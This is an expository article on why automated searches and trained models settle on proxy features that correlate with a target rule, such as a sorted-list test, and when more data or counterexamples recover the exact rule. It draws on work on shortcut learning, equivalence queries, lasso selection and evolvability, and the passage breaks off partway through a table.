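# Proxy features in automated search: why a search settles on a correlate of its target and when it never finds the exact rule

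## What it means to track a target without encoding it

An automated search is a program that generates many candidate rules, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the one with the best score. Scientists use such searches to find equations in data, programmers use them to find better code, and training a neural network is a similar kind of search. The winning rule often gives the right answer on nearly all the examples but computes something other than what the search was meant to find. Such a rule is a *proxy feature*, or proxy for short.

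Machine learning research mostly calls this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Two related ideas are Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise it, and specification gaming, scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) noted that shortcut learning still had no unified formal definition. Much of the vagueness goes away when the target is exact, because a proxy is then a rule that correlates with the target but gives a different answer on at least one input.

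### The sorted list

The *target predicate* is the exact yes-or-no rule that the people running a search want it to find. Many practical aims are never made that exact. Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, describes an urban planner who wants video clips of cars that suddenly decelerate in an intersection. To turn that aim into an exact rule, someone must decide how hard a car has to brake and where the intersection begins.

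In a toy problem, the inputs are lists of five different numbers, and the target predicate is "the list is sorted", meaning that the numbers rise from left to right. Half of the examples are sorted, and the other half are in a random order that is not ascending. A *feature* is anything a program can compute from an input, such as the sum of the five numbers or the answer to a question about them. A yes-or-no feature can serve directly as a guess at the target.

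One such feature is "the first number is smaller than the last". Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, only one of which is sorted. The feature accepts exactly 60 of the 120, because reversing a list reverses the answer. Those 60 include the sorted order, so the feature wrongly accepts 59 of the 119 unsorted orders and correctly rejects the other 60. A search ranks its candidates by their *score*, which here is the share of examples that a feature classifies correctly. This feature gets all of the sorted half right and 60/119 of the unsorted half, so its score is about 75.2%.

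A stricter feature is "the first number is the smallest and the last is the largest". When it holds, only the middle three numbers can be out of place. They have six possible orders, one of which is sorted, so the feature wrongly accepts 5 of the 119 unsorted orders and scores about 97.9%. With the numbers 1 to 5, the five mistakes are 12435, 13245, 13425, 14235 and 14325. The feature never compares the middle three numbers with each other, though someone who saw only the score might take it for a sorting test with a small bug.

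Each of those five orders is a *counterexample*, an input on which the proxy and the target predicate disagree. The *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs that are counterexamples. As the last two columns show, this rate depends on which inputs are supplied as well as on the rule.

| Rule | Unsorted orders wrongly accepted | Score, half the lists sorted | Disagreement rate, half the lists sorted | Disagreement rate, all 120 orders equally likely |
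|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smaller than last | 59 of 119 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 49.2% |
| First smallest and last largest | 5 of 119 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Every number smaller than the next | 0 of 119 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On a supply of nothing but sorted lists all three rules would be perfect, and so would a rule that always answers yes.

### Propose, score, keep the best

The *search space* is the collection of all features or programs that a search can express and propose. It is usually far too large to go through one by one, so the search works in rounds. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) describes a typical loop for finding useful new columns for a table of data. A language model, a program trained to write text and code, receives a description of the table, some sample rows and the best programs found so far. It writes a batch of new programs, each of which computes extra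 columns. The system discards programs that crash or run too long, trains a prediction model on the enlarged table, and measures that model on a *validation set*, the examples used to score candidates during the search. A program that beats the best score so far becomes the new best, and the high scorers go into the next prompt. The loop never checks what a program computes except through its validation score.

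Older forms of search differ mainly in how they propose candidates. In feature selection, the search picks a subset from a fixed list of features that somebody supplies, either by ranking each feature with a statistic or by training a model on different subsets. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs and makes new ones by random changes and by splicing two parents together. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticEvolve* that these operations recombine code without regard to what it computes. Program search driven by a language model also keeps a population, but replaces the random changes with changes made by the model. The AgenticEvolve system also lets the model run experiments on a program before submitting it for a score.

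Gradient training, the usual method for fitting a neural network, looks different but matches the same description. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training procedure works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the training examples, makes those changes, and repeats. This needs a score that changes smoothly, so that there is a slope to follow. Program search has no such slope. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) describes a space of programs with no fixed dimension and no natural measure of closeness, and a score that jumps irregularly. In gradient training, engineers typically use the validation set later, to choose among trained networks or decide when to stop.

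The winner's validation score is suspect because the search chose the winner for that score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the error measured on a set of examples from the expected error on new ones. The measured error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the examples are independent of the candidates, are drawn independently from one fixed source, and are numerous enough. Picking a winner on the validation set breaks the independence between examples and candidates. A *held-out test* therefore uses examples or conditions that nobody used to steer the search. Peng and colleagues ranked bin-packing programs on 100 hidden sequences of items, then tested the winners on 100 new sequences and on 20 instances from a public library.

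However, a held-out test drawn from the same source will not reveal a proxy. "First smallest and last largest" scores about 97.9% on both the validation lists and a million new lists made in the same way. The test data has to be made differently. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, did this for a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change the right prediction. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average), but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both.

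Tanaka and colleagues use the term *core feature* for the part of the input that a sound prediction should be based on. A *spurious feature* adds information about the answer during training but not in later use. When researchers plant both in an experiment, the core feature defines the label.

### Three strengths of finding the target

People who report that a search "found" a rule may mean any of three things, and the gaps between them are wide.

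The weakest is agreement on the validation set, which is easy to get by luck with the sorted lists. A validation set of 20 lists has ten unsorted ones, and the chance that none of the ten is a counterexample to the 97.9% proxy is (114/119)¹⁰, about 65%. With 100 lists the chance is still 12%. *PatternMiner* (2026), which uses small trained models to look for exact conditions in mathematics, reports the same problem in real research. A rerun of its search over 37 selected features recovered the known conditions but also produced spurious candidates, and removing them took a check against 83,689 separate positive examples.

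A stronger condition is that the two rules agree on every input of interest. This is *exact recovery*, and logicians would say that the two rules have the same extension. The definition leaves open which inputs are of interest. With five numbers, one can try all 120 orders, but most real problems have too many inputs to try them all.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rule can fit every example without being the intended rule. The study gave AI models and people puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a text version with numbers for colours, proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number,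 and removing the first two. That rule worked on every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a rule about the second smallest of the least frequent colour numbers. This rule also gave the right answer on the test grid, so scoring the answers could not have revealed that it was unintended. Across 480 puzzles, about 27% of the correct answers by OpenAI's o3 rested on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is rough, since some 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify.

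The strongest claim is that the search found something that computes the target by the same rule. One program can test whether a list is sorted by comparing each number with the next, and another by sorting a copy and checking whether it equals the original. They give the same answer for every list but work differently. Trained networks can differ in this way too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then swapped internal activity between runs on different inputs to find the smallest group of units that carries the odd-or-even information. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. For another pair of networks, they proved that no number of trials that only set the input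 and read the output at a fixed delay can tell the two apart, whereas recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Even looking inside a network may not identify a single algorithm, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one can match the internal workings of the same network perfectly.

Sorting a copy of a list and comparing it with the original is an exact test of "the list is sorted", not a proxy for it, because it gives the right answer for every list. A proxy fails to recover the target exactly. How a test works matters mainly to people who want to know how a system will behave on inputs they have not tried.

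### Flukes and leaked answers

Features that aren't proxies can also score high, for reasons that call for other remedies. A random fluke, for example, has no real relation to the target but happens to match it on the examples tested. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recalls a cartoon in which researchers test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour passes. Suppose a search tries a thousand features such as "the third number is even", each as good as an independent coin toss. On 20 lists, about six of them will get 16 or more right, enough to outrank the proxy "first smaller than last", which usually gets 75%. On 2,000 lists, the best of the thousand will get only about 54% right, while the proxy will still get 75%.

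Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect across 2,047 real datasets. Running the same method from ten random starting points and reporting the best run raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) This gain disappeared by 5,000 rows. Choosing among different methods by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040, and part of that gain remained at 100,000 rows because some of the methods really were better. A proxy likewise really is better than the worse candidates, so more data of the same kind will not remove its lead.

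An answer leaks when the data gives the rule information it should not have. If the file of lists stored all the sorted ones first, for example, the row number would give a perfect score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles that contained both leaks and a proxy. The subject label alone classified every article correctly, because real and fake articles had no subject labels in common. The name of the news agency appeared in 99.2% of the real articles, and 19.4% of the test articles had exact copies in the training data. Verma removed all three, and the F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was editorial style, since the real articles all came from one newswire. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same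 models ranked true and false statements barely better than chance.

The line between a leak and a proxy is not sharp, and an agency's name in the text could count as either. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) acknowledges that relying on clues present in training but absent in use resembles shortcut learning, but classifies it as leakage because it inflates the performance estimate. For a search, the practical difference is that one can delete a leak such as a row number or a duplicate, while a proxy such as the order of the first and last numbers is a legitimate part of the list, and the target depends on it.

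### Two questions

Whether a search ends with the target or a proxy depends on whether the target scores higher than the proxy and, if it does, whether the search can reach it.

If the validation set contains none of the five counterexamples, "first smallest and last largest" ties with the target at 100%, and the choice between them depends on something else, perhaps a preference for shorter rules or the order of discovery. More or better-chosen examples would break the tie. They wouldn't help if the search space contained only rules about the positions of the smallest and largest numbers, because every such rule gives the same answer on the sorted order as on the five counterexamples and so can't score above 97.9%. The target may also be in the search space but never be proposed, because the steps leading to it don't improve the score.

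*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the training labels from how easily a model can extract it from the input. Its synthetic datasets contained a more reliable core feature and a shortcut that was easier to extract. Linear models were relatively unbiased between the two, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make neural networks rely too heavily on the shortcut.

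## Theory: when the score does not prefer the target to the proxy

Several things can stop the target predicate from scoring higher than every proxy, and more data helps with only some of them.

### Data without counterexamples

Suppose someone makes the unsorted half of the sorted-list data by reversing sorted lists. Every unsorted list then runs from largest to smallest, so "first smaller than last" classifies all the examples correctly, as does any other comparison of an earlier number with a later one, such as "second smaller than third". A rule that depends only on the order of five numbers assigns yes or no to each of 120 orders, so there are 2¹²⁰ possible rules. The data include only two of these orders, ascending and descending. A rule can assign either answer to each of the other 118 and still fit the data, so 2¹¹⁸ rules (about 3 × 10³⁵) reach 100%. Only one of them is the target,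 and all of them would still score 100% on any number of additional lists made the same way.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. If the procedure selects only on that performance, its choice among them is arbitrary. The paper's simplest example is a simulated epidemic with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 1.3 per day with a one-day infectious period gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day period. Yet about 3% of the population is infectious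 at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 40% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. The variant they keep may affect the trait, or it may only be correlated with one that does. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants from outside that group. A score's performance on the first group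 was a poor predictor of its performance on the second (rank correlation 0.135).

### Too few counterexamples

If the source does produce counterexamples, a proxy scores perfectly only until one appears. With a disagreement rate of d, the chance that n independent examples contain no counterexample is (1 − d)ⁿ. For "first smallest and last largest", d is about 0.021, so the chance is about 12% for 100 examples and falls below 1% at 217. For "first smaller than last", d is about 0.248, so the chance is only 0.3% for 20 examples.

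A search tries many candidates, and any one of them may be lucky. Suppose that N candidates each have a disagreement rate of at least ε. The chance that one or more of them survives n examples is at most the sum of their separate chances, N(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than Ne^(−εn). To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, a disagreement rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, that comes to 1,682 examples. For a thousand candidates it is 991, so a search space a thousand times larger needs less than twice the data. However, N has to count every candidate the search could have proposed, not only those it tried, because a search that reuses one validation set chooses later candidates based on earlier scores.

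The bound guarantees a low disagreement rate, which is weaker than exact recovery. To exclude every proxy, ε must be as small as the smallest disagreement rate a wrong rule can have. With five numbers, a rule that wrongly accepts a single unsorted order has a disagreement rate of 0.42%, and about 4,000 examples are enough for a million candidates. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 orders, and the same guarantee requires about 122 million examples.

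When candidates far outnumber examples, a couple of irrelevant variables can, by chance, resemble a true predictor closely enough to replace it. Fan and Lv (2009) drew this conclusion in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* after simulating 50 observations of 1,000 or 10,000 mutually independent variables. More observations would remove the resemblance.

### Asking for a counterexample

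Random examples are a slow way to expose a good proxy, because the proxy and the target agree on most of them. It takes 48 random examples on average to find the first counterexample to "first smallest and last largest", whereas somebody who knows the target could supply 12435 at once. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) formalizes this kind of help. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule, and a teacher either confirms that it is equivalent to the target, which means the learner has recovered the target exactly, or returns a counterexample.

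Angluin also analyzed the case where random examples replace the teacher. The learner checks its i-th proposal against a batch of fresh examples and accepts the proposal if it gets them all right. If the batch has (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε examples, the chance of wrongly accepting a rule with a disagreement rate above ε is at most δ/2ⁱ. These chances add up to no more than δ over the whole search, so the learner's final rule is probably close to the target.

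A rule can agree with the target on nearly every input and still be the wrong rule, as in Angluin's example of a single hidden string. The target is "the input is s", where s is a particular 20-bit string, and the search space contains all 1,048,576 rules of this form. Any two of these rules disagree on only two strings. If every string is equally likely, almost any guess will match the random examples.

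Equivalence queries would find s, but the learner might need 1,048,575 of them, because an unhelpful teacher can answer each wrong guess by returning the guessed string itself, which rules out only that guess. If the learner may propose rules from outside the search space, it can propose the majority vote of all the rules not yet ruled out. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so 20 queries are enough for any collection of a million rules. For the hidden string, one query is enough, because the majority vote is "always no" and its only counterexample is s.

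Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, kept the learner inside the search space but assumed a less adversarial teacher. If the teacher picks a counterexample at random, each wrong guess has a one-in-two chance of revealing s, since the guess and s are the only strings in dispute. They proved that, for any finite search space and any teacher whose choice would be the same if the guess and the target were swapped, the expected number of queries is at most proportional to the *Littlestone dimension*. This is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers matches some rule in the search space. The result also covers a teacher who always returns the simplest input in dispute.

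In practice, counterexamples help language models a great deal. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked models to infer a hidden regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Some runs received randomly chosen labelled strings. In the others, a program compared each guess with the target and returned templates, each representing a whole family of counterexamples. On the hardest expressions of the simpler kind, the success rate was 3.2% with random strings, 23.8% with counterexamples, and 38.1% when the model also reviewed and repaired its guesses. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of counterexamples, because one template carries more information than one string and the program needed the target to produce the templates. Engineers who can check a candidate in some other way use a similar loop,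 known as counterexample-guided synthesis.

### Targets outside the search space

Angluin assumed that the language of rules contains at least one expression for the target, and called the choice of language crucial. If the language has no such expression, a search can receive every counterexample and still end with a proxy.

Suppose a rule for identifying sorted lists can compare at most a fixed number of pairs. It must give the same answer for all lists that its comparisons can't distinguish. At best, it accepts only the sorted lists and any unsorted lists that give the same comparison results.

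| Comparisons allowed | A best rule | Unsorted orders wrongly accepted | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First smaller than second | 59 of 119 | 75.2% |
| 2 | First three numbers rise | 19 of 119 | 92.0% |
| 3 | First four numbers rise | 4 of 119 | 98.3% |
| 4 | All five numbers rise | 0 of 119 | 100% |

When rules are limited to three comparisons, a counterexample only moves the search from one proxy to another. The list 12354 refutes "first four numbers rise", but the search can switch to "last four numbers rise", which rejects 12354 and accepts 21345. Once the data include all four lists with one neighbouring pair swapped (21345, 13245, 12435 and 12354), no rule in the space fits, because each swap can be detected only by comparing the swapped pair directly, which takes four comparisons in total. If the labels contain no errors, the failure to find a perfect candidate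 then suggests that the search space is too small.

The missing expression can also make the right variable look useless. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), the quantity to predict is x², and x is spread evenly around zero. A search restricted to multiples of x finds that the best multiple is zero, so it drops the only variable that matters.

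### A charge for size

Many searches subtract a penalty from the scores of long programs. The penalty can break a tie in favour of a sensible rule over a list of special cases, but it can also keep the exact rule from scoring highest.

In a language with single symbols for the smallest and the largest number in the list, the proxy "first equals smallest and last equals largest" takes seven nodes, counting each symbol in the program as one node. The exact test, which joins four comparisons between neighbours with three "and"s, takes fifteen. With a penalty of 0.3 points per node, the proxy scores 97.9 − 2.1 = 95.8 points and the target scores 100 − 4.5 = 95.5. The target's eight extra nodes lose 2.4 points, but its higher accuracy gains only 2.1. More data does not change this, because the penalty per node grows in proportion to the number of lists. It equals three correct answers when there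 are 1,000 lists and 3,000 when there are a million.

The outcome also depends on which symbols the language has. If it has one for sorting, "the list equals its sorted copy" takes only four nodes, and the same penalty per node favours the target.

The *minimum description length* principle sets the penalty in a way that more data can overcome. It prefers the rule that gives the shortest total message, counting the bits needed to write down the rule and the bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the inputs and the rule. The exact rule needs no corrections. A proxy with disagreement rate d needs a record of which answers are wrong, and an efficient code for that record takes

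−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)

bits per example on average. For the 97.9% proxy this is about 0.147 bits. If the exact program is 20 bits longer, it becomes the better choice after about 20/0.147 ≈ 136 examples. By then the data will typically contain about three counterexamples, which up to that point were cheaper to list as exceptions than to explain. A slightly better code, which exploits the fact that this proxy errs only on lists it accepts, lowers the cost to 0.127 bits and moves the crossover to about 158 examples.

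Standard statistical penalties behave similarly. Fan and Lv describe two, AIC and BIC, which both subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, a measure of fit summed over all the examples. For each parameter, AIC subtracts 1 and BIC subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of examples. Between a thousand and a million examples, the BIC penalty per parameter rises from about 3.5 to 6.9, while a steady advantage per example becomes a thousand times larger in total. A penalty on the average score, like the 0.3 points per node, does not shrink relative to that advantage as examples are added.

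For the regular expressions, a preference for short answers mattered little once there were many counterexamples. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to prefer simple expressions, along with the limits on length and nesting, success on the hardest group in that comparison fell from 76.2% to 71.4%, a difference of one run in 21. Without the preference, the models began with long, overly specific expressions, but later counterexamples ruled these out.

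### Labels that the proxy predicts better

Wrong labels do not necessarily make a proxy score higher than the target. Suppose an assistant flips each label with probability η, regardless of the list. The target then scores 1 − η, and a proxy with disagreement rate d scores 1 − η − d(1 − 2η), which is lower whenever η is below one half. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the sorted-list target scores 75% and the 97.9% proxy about 73.9%. This gap is half what it was with correct labels, so detecting it takes more data.

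The proxy outscores the target when the labeling errors match the proxy's own errors. An assistant who checks only the two ends of each list will label all five counterexamples as sorted, so the proxy scores 100% and the target 97.9%. Labels that measure the wrong thing have the same effect, and collecting more of them only makes the proxy's lead more certain.

The best-known constructed case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The target predicate is "the digit is 5 or higher". They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each image red or green to match the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in the other. The shape of the digit predicts the resulting label 75% of the time, and the colour predicts it 85% of the time on average. Because the colour was assigned after the flips, it carries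 information about them that the shape lacks. When the two disagree, the colour is more often right, so even a rule that uses both does best by following the colour.

In the test set, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The training score is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network also memorised some individual images. A network that saw only grey images scored about 73% on both.

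A regression example in the same work has no mislabelled data. A cause x₁ produces y with random variation of variance 10, and y produces an effect x₂ with random variation of variance 1. The best linear prediction of y puts a weight of 0.09 on x₁ and 0.91 on x₂. Using x₂ as well as x₁ cuts the average squared error from 10 to 0.91, because x₂ reflects the random variation in y that x₁ cannot predict. Finding a rule that still works after x₂ changes requires scoring candidates on something other than this error.

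Arjovsky and colleagues proposed such a score. It adds a penalty when the best way to use a model's output differs between the two training sets, as it does for colour. On Colored MNIST this raised test accuracy to 66.9%, while accuracy on the training sets fell to 70.8%. But the penalty isn't dependable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, making colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and the penalty failed.

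The conflict disappears if shape determines the label exactly. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built a version of Colored MNIST with no flipped labels, in which colour correlates with the label only because of how the images were selected. A rule based on shape can then score 100%, while one based on colour cannot.

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of conflict a structural failure. They cite the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate rule for those photographs would have to use the ink. Retraining the model with only the random starting point changed is a rough way to distinguish a structural failure from underspecification. The retrained models should share a structural defect, but their defects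 will differ if the problem is underspecified.

### A proxy that more data never removes

A score can also favour a proxy permanently even when the search space contains the target, the data source is fair and the proxy adds nothing to the prediction. Zhao and Yu (2006) proved this for the lasso, a widely used method of feature selection, in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*.

The *Lasso* fits a formula in which each variable x has a coefficient β. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues explain in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) that this penalty pulls every non-zero coefficient towards zero with the same force, so some reach exactly zero and their variables drop out. Exact recovery here means keeping all the variables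 in the true formula and no others, with the right sign on each coefficient.

In Zhao and Yu's smallest example, the true formula is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. The search also has access to a third variable,

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e,

where e is independent noise that also has variance 1. Anyone who knows x₁ and x₂ learns nothing more about y from x₃.

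Whether the Lasso can leave x₃ out depends on the *irrepresentable condition*. For each irrelevant variable, find the weights with which the true predictors best reproduce it, which here are 2/3 and 2/3. Multiply each weight by the sign of the matching true coefficient, and add up the results. The condition holds if the absolute value of the sum is below 1 for every irrelevant variable. In matrix form it reads

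|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)| < 1,

where C₁₁ holds the correlations among the true predictors and C₂₁ those between the irrelevant variables and the true ones. If β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 3, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 and the condition fails. If β₁ = −2 and β₂ = 3, the sum is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 and it holds.

x₃ enters the fit because it can replace parts of x₁ and x₂ with a smaller total coefficient. Suppose a fit uses only x₁ and x₂, both with positive coefficients. Raising the coefficient of x₃ from zero to a small amount t and lowering the other two by 2t/3 each changes the predictions by only te/3, so with n observations the sum of squared errors rises by about nt²/9. The sum of the absolute coefficients falls by t/3, which reduces the penalty by λt/3. For a small enough t, this reduction is larger than the rise in squared error, because t² shrinks faster than t. The best value is t = 3λ/(2n). A weaker penalty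 makes the coefficient of x₃ smaller but not zero, and even with no penalty, noise in the data makes it non-zero. When the true coefficients have opposite signs, the same change shrinks one and enlarges the other by the same amount, so the penalty rises by λt.

Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed set of variables, the probability of exact recovery approaches 1 as data accumulates if the condition holds and λ grows at a suitable rate. If the condition fails, the probability does not approach 1, even if one chooses the best λ for each dataset with hindsight. *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) states the same negative result for any schedule of penalties. The Lasso may still get a particular dataset right if the noise happens to push the coefficient of x₃ down and cancel the effect of the penalty. Zhao and Yu's proof implies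 that in the three-variable example this happens at most half the time in the long run. In their run with 1,000 observations and coefficients of 2 and 3, x₃ was the first variable to enter as they relaxed the penalty, and it never left.

An irrelevant variable can violate the condition without closely resembling any one true predictor. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) works through a case with four uncorrelated true predictors and a fifth variable that has the same correlation ρ with each of them. The sum can reach 4ρ, so the guarantee no longer covers every combination of signs once ρ reaches 1/4. Zhao and Yu tested the condition on random correlation matrices in which a quarter of the variables were true predictors. It held for 72.7% of the matrices with 8 variables, 22.3% with 32 and 4.3% with 64. Real data may not look like random matrices, but the condition is hard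 to meet when there are many true predictors.

The failure changes the fitted formula only a little. Meinshausen and Yu showed that, under weaker conditions, the Lasso still keeps all the important variables with high probability, and the false ones it adds have very small coefficients. A small coefficient on x₃ hardly matters for predicting y on data from the same source, but it can mislead a scientist who reads the selected variables as a list of causes.

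The data in this example contain enough information to identify the true set, but the score misses it because it penalizes the size of the coefficients instead of their number. Zhao and Yu point out that scoring every subset of the variables with BIC or description length finds the true set, given enough data. The number of subsets to score grows from 8 with three variables to about 1.1 trillion with 40.

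## Theory: when the target scores best but the search cannot reach it

Scoring every subset soon becomes impractical, so most searches build a candidate by small changes and keep those that raise its score. Such a search never finds the exact rule if no series of improving steps leads to it, even if that rule has the highest score in the search space.

### One feature at a time

*Forward selection* starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the score most. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin tosses and the target is their *exclusive or* (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of them is heads. Knowing x₁ alone does not help predict the target, because x₂ is still equally likely to be heads or tails. A third feature, z, is a noisy copy of the target, wrong at random a quarter of the time.

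| Features the rule may use | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 50% |
| z alone | 75% |
| z with x₁, or z with x₂ | 75% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

Forward selection takes z first. Adding either of the other features then gives no improvement on 75%, so a search that stops when no addition helps ends with the proxy. A search that keeps adding features reaches 100% at the third step, but z stays in the set because plain forward selection never removes a feature. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses an XOR example to show why it is risky to discard variables that look useless on their own.

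Keeping z would do no harm if the final model didn't use it, but some models do. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, tested trees on a target that is yes when A₀ and A₁ are both on or B₀ and B₁ are both on. They added one random feature and a proxy that matched the label 75% of the time. Any single true input predicts the label correctly at most 68.75% of the time, and three standard tree-building programs all put the proxy at the root.

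The trees became more accurate when John and colleagues removed the proxy. *Backward elimination* removed it automatically. This method starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal helps most or hurts least, so it scores each feature while the others are still present. It cut the error from 18.8% to 0% on this problem. Another problem had five relevant inputs and five random ones, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of the relevant inputs were on. Backward elimination cut the error there from 50% to 0%.

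Trying every subset, where feasible, also avoids the trap, but it can fail in another way. John and colleagues discuss a program that looks for the smallest set of features that determines the label. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would choose only the social security number.

### Search by correlation

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant devised a general model of step-by-step search in order to ask which mechanisms biological evolution could produce. In Valiant (2006), *Evolvability*, an ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to each combination of n inputs. A *representation* r is a formula or circuit that computes some function of the same inputs. Its performance is its correlation with the ideal function,

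Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x and D(x) is the probability of x. Agreements add to the sum and disagreements subtract from it, so performance is twice the accuracy minus one. A rule that is right 75% of the time has a performance of 0.5.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current representation, and a random sample of inputs gives an estimate of each variant's performance. A variant is beneficial if it beats the current representation by at least a set tolerance, and neutral if the difference is smaller. Selection picks a beneficial variant at random, or a neutral one if there are none. A class of targets is *evolvable* if this process very probably gets close to any target in the class from any starting point. The numbers of variants, examples and generations may grow only polynomially in n and 1/ε, where ε is the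 permitted shortfall in performance.

A *conjunction* is a rule such as "x₁ is on and x₄ is off". Mutations can add a condition, delete one or swap one for another, which gives about n² variants with n inputs. Valiant proved that conjunctions without "off" conditions are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally likely. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) reports that the same algorithm works when each input is on with some other fixed probability. A *parity* is true when an odd number of the inputs in a chosen subset are on, and XOR is the smallest interesting case. Valiant proved that parities are not evolvable.

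Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it from *correlational statistical queries*. In such a query, the learner submits a function h and receives its correlation with the target, accurate to within a tolerance τ. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) outlines the proof. A variant's performance is a correlation of this kind, so a learner can use queries to simulate evolution step by step. For the converse, Feldman reduced the queries to tests of whether a correlation is above or below a threshold, and designed an evolutionary process that performs these tests.

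The theorem therefore limits every search that learns about its target only through the approximate accuracy of its candidates, however it chooses them. Splicing two parents, as genetic programming does, can reduce the number of generations needed, but Reyzin reports a proof that it amounts to asking correlational queries in parallel. Recording false alarms and misses separately doesn't help much either, because when the distribution of inputs is fixed and known, any average over labelled examples can be computed from correlations with the target and averages that don't involve the labels.

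### Two questions about a shuffled list

On lists of five different numbers in random order, a search can build up some targets gradually but not others. For "the list is sorted", it can start from "always yes" and add one comparison at a time.

| Conditions joined by "and" | Orders accepted | Score, all 120 orders equally likely | Score, half the lists sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always yes) | 120 | 0.8% | 50.0% |
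| First smaller than second | 60 | 50.8% | 75.2% |
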